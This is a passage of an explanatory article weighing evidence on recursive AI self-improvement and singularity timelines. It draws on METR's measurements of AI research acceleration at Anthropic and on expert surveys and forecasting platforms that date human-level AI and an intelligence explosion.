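A small error in either number can reverse the answer. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, the loop runs away, but if the values are swapped, it fades. Nobody has measured either number that precisely for AI research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort. So b is above zero in those industries, and presumably in AI too. But unlike a better tractor, better AI may be able to supply the extra research effort itself.

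Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that a could exceed b in this notation.

### Experiments, delays and work that only people can do

AI companies need computers to try out their ideas, but the simple model treats researchers as the only input to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only about 10% for final training runs.

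Suppose a company has enough computers for 1,000 experiments a month, and AI gives it a hundred times as many researchers. The researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, but they still can't run more than 1,000 a month. How much faster the company progresses depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, the two replace each other easily, so the feedback loop could accelerate without more computers. In the second, which accounts for the growing expense of experiments on the largest AI systems, they can hardly replace each other, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra computers. The data on computing and wages were limited,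 and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around the shortage. Better algorithms also let each experiment run with less computing, so the same computers can run more of them. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but much less if the experiments have to grow along with the systems.

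Training a new system from scratch also takes months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay of this kind between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. A fixed delay rules out a finite-time singularity. If every round of improvement takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Progress could still be far too fast for people to follow.

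Some research tasks may also resist automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates gains in efficiency, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, from gains in capability, which let AI take over tasks that only people could do before.

Imagine a ten-week project in which one week of work needs a person. If AI did the other nine weeks' work instantly, the project would take one week, a tenfold speed-up. Making the AI more efficient would not shorten the project further. To reach a twentyfold speed-up, AI would also have to do half of the person's week of work.

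AI may likewise improve only some of the algorithms used to train a system. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, the cost falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which would look like the start of an intelligence explosion while it lasted.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. The models had budgets of up to $10,000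 to improve on a record from March 2026, and their contributions were small. By then, contestants had already found most of the easy improvements (the low apples), so the agents might do better on a project that fewer people had worked on.

### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates to test whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies added no more people or computers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

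The test measures AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. In past data, one point on the index corresponds to a roughly 15% gain in software efficiency. The efficiency of AI software has about tripled each year, and so has the research effort companies put into it. Research effort has therefore had to grow by about 15% for each 15% gain in efficiency to keep progress from slowing.

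If one more point of capability raises a company's research effort by at least 15%, that provides the extra effort needed for the next point, and the loop can sustain itself. If it raises effort by less, progress slows unless the company adds people or computers.

The best available estimate is that engineers become about 9% more productive with each point that a model's score rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI sped up engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers thought that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

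Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, but they think it is getting stronger. They also think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a newer one by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who puts the gain at tenfold, counting improvements beyond the initial stage of training. If Ho is right and research effort still only tripled, each unit of effort achieved about twice as much as they assumed, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimate of 9%.

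Newer survey answers are also higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in October 2026 that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as productive. A twelvefold gain over 16 points would be about 17% a point, above the 15% threshold. But the internal model almost certainly scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would be smaller.

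METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them casually in the company's chat system. A person who writes code twelve times as fast also doesn't make the whole company twelve times as fast, since everyone may still be waiting for the same experiments.

In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill reviewed the possible limits, including data, computing power and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

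### What tests of AI systems show

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

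METR can't say how much more, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Before the measurements reached this ceiling, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would become a working month by spring 2027 and a working year by the middle of 2028. But the post forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spent on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't keep multiplying once it is large.

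A system with a time horizon of one month might not be able to replace a researcher for a month. It would still fail half of METR's month-long tasks, even though these have clear instructions and results that are easy to check. Research projects often begin with a vague question, and nobody can score the answer automatically.

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't have a fixed ceiling, since Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. The best publicly known score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, which together should add about 17 points a year. A new feedback loop therefore isn't needed to explain the public scores.

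Public scores leave out the systems that companies keep to themselves, though, and those are the ones doing the research.

### What happens inside the companies

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on how Claude rates its own work. The company also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. An AI system can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the overall pace, especially if people kept the hardest parts.

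METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the feedback loop so far. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

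METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty. If that is right, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

METR's result was higher than many people expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi mentions one AI researcher who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 shortly before, and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released.

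Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the index could overstate the real gain.

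Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

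The report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and a company selling shares gains if investors believe that its product improves itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. METR does not accept payment from AI companies, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also criticised Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR adds that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

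Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, that doesn't show it will double again, because a useful tool that everyone has now adopted would raise the pace only once, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep raising it. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

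OpenAI has published less. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on an internal index of self-improvement in July 2026, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers work such as debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not released all the tasks or the formula that combines them, so 57.9% is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how much research AI can do. OpenAI reports that its agents needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

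Researchers at Princeton and several other institutions ran a more independent test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and a $3,000 budget for each. The people who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

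The agents could read the literature, set up the computers and run hundreds of experiments. They were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue and at giving up on ones that had failed. Neither agent spent even half its budget. When they reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mostly failed to fix them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and a reviewer may judge a stranger's attempt at his own question harshly. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where research advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant. It fits less well with a company comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. Making a good decision at one point in someone else's project may be easier than directing a project from start to finish.

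Good's process cannot begin unless AI also gets better at making improvements. Huxiu describes an automated system that ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successively better versions of itself, but nobody showed that the last version was better than the first at producing the next one. Across the field, Wen (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that some systems have improved the way they make later changes, but only in limited settings, and that none has shown reliably accelerating improvement. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

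### Whether human-level AI would lead to a singularity

Vinge thought that if AI became as good as people at all of this, a more intelligent machine would soon follow. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for this more fully in *The Singularity* (2010). Like Good, he argued that each machine could build a slightly better one. He thought that small differences in ability can make large differences to what someone designs. Alan Turing, for example, was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, but he helped to invent the computer. Chalmers allowed that a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop could interrupt the process.

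The example of Turing shows that a little more ability can sometimes achieve a lot, but not that this would keep happening at every step, as a singularity requires.

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, doubts that it would. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks slow the whole process to the speed of its slowest part, and that hardware faces physical limits. Research on computer chips illustrates the first problem, since by the 2010s it took about eighteen times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors as it had in the early 1970s.

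Diminishing returns alone don't prevent a runaway loop. While the required number of researchers rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose roughly a millionfold. If chips had supplied research labor in proportion to their transistors, research effort would have grown far faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger, because chip research also needs factories and test runs, and better chips don't provide more of either.

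Kevin Kelly objected in his essay *Thinkism* (2008) that intelligence can't solve problems by thought alone, because we can learn how nature works only through experiments, and many experiments can't be hurried. For example, finding out whether a treatment keeps people healthy for thirty years takes a long time, however clever its designer.

Kelly's objection is much weaker against an intelligence explosion in software, where an experiment may take hours, than against Kurzweil's version of the singularity, which depends on medical robots and links between brains and computers.

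Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers took the prospect of a runaway loop seriously in a September 2026 paper. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These support an early date for AIs that are capable researchers, but we can't infer from them how hard the remaining research will be once AI is doing it.

An intelligence explosion might also leave much of the economy unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could improve very quickly at mathematics and programming, where it can check its own answers, and slowly at everything else. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.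 If progress in narrow abilities did not carry over to broad ones, Good's intelligence explosion could happen without the economic singularity.

### Slowdowns and the two deadlines

Both deadlines are much further away than the timescales in the feedback model. If the loop became self-sustaining in 2030, with a first doubling that took one year and a − b at 0.2, the curve would reach infinity in late 2037. An intelligence explosion would therefore run into whatever limits exist well before 2045.

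If the loop never becomes self-sustaining, AI progress will depend on how many more computers and people companies can add. They can't keep adding them at the present rate, because the computing used for training, which grows four- to fivefold a year, would have to increase nearly two-thousandfold in five years. By the estimates above, software accounts for only about two-fifths of the rise in capability, so progress would slow by more than half if training computing stopped growing. It might slow more than that, because some algorithmic improvements work only on larger systems.

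The feedback evidence therefore doesn't particularly support 2045. If the returns are high, an intelligence explosion before 2045 is plausible, but if they are low, the evidence doesn't point to any date. The extra 21 years before 2066 matter most if the returns are low, because they leave time for better chips or new methods.

Anthropic's doubled pace could also stay constant. The progress that someone in 2026 might have expected over the nineteen years to 2045 would then take nine and a half years, ending in about 2036. But Kurzweil's threshold is a quantity of computing power, so faster software research would not bring it forward by as much.

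Companies and governments could also slow AI down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed it. A one-year pause by everyone would move the late-2037 date to late 2038. Halving the pace from 2030 would move it to mid-2045. A pause by one company would delay the date much less, since its competitors could carry on.

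Shortages could have a larger effect than a pause. If extra AI researchers have no computers for their experiments because chips or power are scarce, the return to research effort falls. That could lower a − b from 0.2 to −0.2, and the curve would then never reach infinity. Local opposition is already limiting supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

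Medical research adds a further delay for people who hope the singularity will save their lives. If an intelligence explosion in 2037 produced a promising treatment for ageing that needed a ten-year trial, the results would come in 2047, after Kurzweil's date but nineteen years before 2066.

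## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Nobody can yet calculate a date for the singularity from the pace of AI research, so several organisations collect people's judgements. The dates they report run from 2027 to the end of the century. Most are for human-level AI or something close to it, and only a few questions concern an intelligence explosion.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work.

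Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies. It excluded replies from people it had invited by mistake, analysed the remaining 1,580, and published the results in September 2026. The researchers' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence will exist by 2042.

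AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year each combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for every task moved most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between them. Researchers' life expectancies hardly changed, so a tendency to predict that AI will arrive near the end of one's own life can't explain the shift. Some of it may come from surveying different people, because AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two venues in 2022 and at six in 2023.

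The 2042 date was already old when it was published. The researchers had given their answers almost a year before the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic began.

The 56-year gap between the two columns in 2024 is hard to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one question or the other, so nobody has to reconcile the two answers. In 2016, when researchers were asked how likely each milestone was within twenty years, the median answer was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

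People who are asked about all occupations answer questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, beforehand, which may remind them how much a job involves. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the different definitions and wording explain part of the gap but doesn't know why it is so large.

The blogger Zvi pointed out in *AI Impacts Survey* that researchers who believed both 2023 dates would expect AI to become better than people at everything, including AI research, about two human generations before machines could do every job. He suspected that the respondents had not thought very hard about it. Whatever the cause, rewording the question moved their estimates by half a century, so these are not firm opinions.

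### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts asks some researchers for the years in which they think the probability of the event will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks others for the probability that the event will have happened within three set periods, such as ten or twenty years. People who give probabilities consistently imply later dates than people who give years. For example, a researcher might say the probability will reach 50% in 2045, but answer "30%" if asked how likely the event is by 2045.

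AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can differ from the median of the years in which the individual curves reach 50%. If three researchers put the chance of the event happening by 2045 at 95%, 45% and 40%, the average is 60%, so the group's date falls before 2045, even though two of the three think the event is more likely to happen later or never.

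Adamczewski (2024) tested these choices on the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Replacing the smooth curves with ones that passed exactly through each person's points made little difference. He preferred the median curve to the average, though he was unsure which was better. He also merged the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, because he found that people mostly quoted the earlier date, 2047, and left out 2116.

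Another weakness of the 2116 date is that it depends partly on the curves that AI Impacts fitted to researchers' answers, because those who gave probabilities for set periods were asked about no more than fifty years ahead.

### Researchers who did not reply

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. If those who replied expect AI sooner than those who didn't, the published dates are too early.

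Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, people worried about AI would be over-represented in the results.

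Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part in order to reach more than enthusiasts. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of the respondents, 10.3% reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much more than a tenth of the sample.

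A tenth of respondents is too few to move the result far. If all of them gave early dates and AI Impacts dropped them, the median would move only to what is now the 55th percentile. But this covers only one group, and the nine in ten researchers who didn't reply in 2024 might differ from those who did in ways nobody has thought to check.

Most of Grace's defence concerns the answers about human extinction, but one of her checks also applies to the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. If they had responded at the average rate, the survey's date would have been slightly earlier. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less, but industry researchers in the 2023 survey gave much the same dates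 as academics.

Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated assumption. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are very reliable.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoids the problem of a changing sample by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

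The panel's latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

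The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median arrival date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Because these dates are conditional, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%.

FRI also published the experts' conditional dates for 25% and 75%, so the same calculation works for other years.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
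|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the probability rises evenly between these years, the overall chance is about 31% by 2045, reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, and is about 60% by 2066.

These percentages are approximate because multiplying the medians of two answers doesn't always give the median of the products. In a panel of three, for example, Ann might give AGI a 95% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, an 80% chance of arriving by 2050. Bob gives 80% and 20%, and Carol gives 30% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 76% for Ann, 16% for Bob and 15% for Carol, so the true median is 16%.

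If Bob and Carol swapped their second answers, Ann's overall chance would still be 76%, but Bob's would be 40% and Carol's 6%, making the median exactly 40%. The shortcut works in this case because the people who are surest that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That seems likely on a real panel, so 40% is probably not far off, but we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

FRI also complicated its question by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This lets FRI settle the forecast even if people still argue about the definition. For the panel's first report, in 2025, FRI had used a similar question, asking what share of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. The average expert said 23%, which the report presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. FRI corrected the wording after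 readers objected in the discussion beneath *Introducing LEAP*.

The mistake matters because the two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would choose the rapid scenario. Otherwise, she expects an ambiguous outcome in which 15% of the panel would choose it. Her answer to FRI's question would be 23.5%, more than twice the probability she gives to such fast progress.

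The panel's near-term forecasts may be too cautious. Experts expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability on METR's test. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a record of accuracy. In July 2026, its forecast for the arrival of "weakly general" AI was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and its forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

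Weakly general AI has to pass for human in conversation, do well on language and school tests, and learn an old video game. The later date is for a system that must also pass a harder conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. Forecasters who expect rapid progress in software could still doubt that robots will be able to assemble the car.

In 2020 Metaculus forecasters put general AI about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, they had moved the date to 2031. In the roughly eighteen months since then, the date has moved slightly later. AI advanced rapidly over that period, but apparently no faster than the forecasters already expected.

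The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its dates more often. The December 2025 model that gave Lifland's date of May 2031 for automated coding also gave July 2034 for AI far beyond human intelligence. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, Isshiki attributes these later dates to limits that the earlier model neglected, such as shortages of power, data centres and chips.

The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI systems' time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. He had also cut the horizon he thought such a coder would need from three years to one, because a recent model had impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the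 dates slightly earlier still.

METR's report on Anthropic prompted a much bigger change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Lifland's own median for its arrival had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

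They reached the new date partly by running their model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress about 1.7 times by November 2026. That figure was their reading of METR's estimate. The median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignored any further speed-up from automation, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the rare runs that match a surprising result makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened, but if the model is wrong, those runs may be wrong about everything else. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

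The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. If Anthropic's total speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused the same share of it, AI had sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. That would give much less reason to bring the date forward.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation when it is only a possibility. He thinks most of the evidence was available months before METR's report, in what the companies had said about their own progress.

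### Why the dates are decades apart

| Forecasters | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotics test | 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
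| FRI's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI at up to five times the cost of human labour | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |

When the same kind of forecaster answers different questions, the dates differ by four years on Metaculus and by 56 years in AI Impacts' survey. FRI asked experts and superforecasters the same question, and their dates differed by only three years. Much of the disagreement in the table could therefore come from the questions, but we can't tell how much because the organisations also chose different people.

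Definitions don't explain all of the difference in dates, though. FRI's standard is easier than AI Impacts' in several ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person. FRI's experts still gave a later date, and they answered more than a year after AI Impacts' researchers.

People also disagree widely within each group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a 2025 FRI question about whether AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with early dates and people with late dates were about equally accurate about 2025, so short-term accuracy doesn't yet show whom to believe.

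Some of the events in the table could also come after an intelligence explosion had started, because FRI counts only AI that people can buy, and companies may keep their best research systems to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 17 expected companies to increasingly reserve systems that are good at coding or AI research for internal use.

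### Questions about an intelligence explosion

A few surveys have asked more directly about an intelligence explosion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews asked them when AI would be able to help create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement.

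About 26% thought AI could already do this, another 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. In total, 83% expected it by 2051, and only 3% answered "never". However, AI could help improve its successor without the pace of improvement rising, so these answers don't show when an intelligence explosion would happen. The sample is also small, and 22% of respondents in the same poll thought AGI already existed.

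The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed about what would happen up to the point where an explosion might begin. They expected AI to become better at coding and mathematics and to turn gradually from an assistant into an independent developer of AI. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of an explosion than researchers at the leading companies.

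FRI asked experts and superforecasters how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of human beings. Experts gave Level 10 an average chance of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A singularity of Kurzweil's kind would surely reach Level 10, so 11% is roughly an upper limit on the chance these experts give it of arriving by 2040. Both groups had raised their expectations since 2025, superforecasters more than experts.

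AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely Good's argument was to be broadly right. The question described AI systems doing nearly all research and development, and a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In each survey, roughly half of the respondents gave the argument at least an even chance.

Most experts in these surveys expected a large acceleration in technological progress eventually, but not straight after high-level machine intelligence arrived. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 20% chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of machines becoming vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller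 and Nick Bostrom had similar results, with a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty.

Combined with the 2042 date, these answers give a rough probability for each deadline. The forecast chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 is 50%. If that probability is spread evenly from 2025, the average arrival date within the period is about eleven and a half years before 2045. If the chance of a tenfold speed-up rises steadily from 20% two years after arrival to 80% after thirty, it is about 40% by 2045 for machines that arrive on that average date. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of arrival gives about a 20% chance of the speed-up by 2045. Machines that arrive between 2042 and 2045 add almost nothing to this estimate.

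In the cases where high-level machine intelligence arrives early, more than thirty years will have passed by 2066, so these cases contribute 80% of 50%, or 40%. If there is another 20% chance that it arrives between 2042 and 2066, that adds about eight percentage points. The researchers' answers therefore imply about a 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up by 2045 and nearly a 50% chance by 2066.

That calculation combines answers from different people in different years, and researchers who have watched AI help with its own development might now expect a shorter delay. It also uses the date for every task. If it used the occupations date of 2098 instead, machines would have less than a 50% chance of reaching the starting point by 2066, and the chance of a speed-up by then would be much lower.
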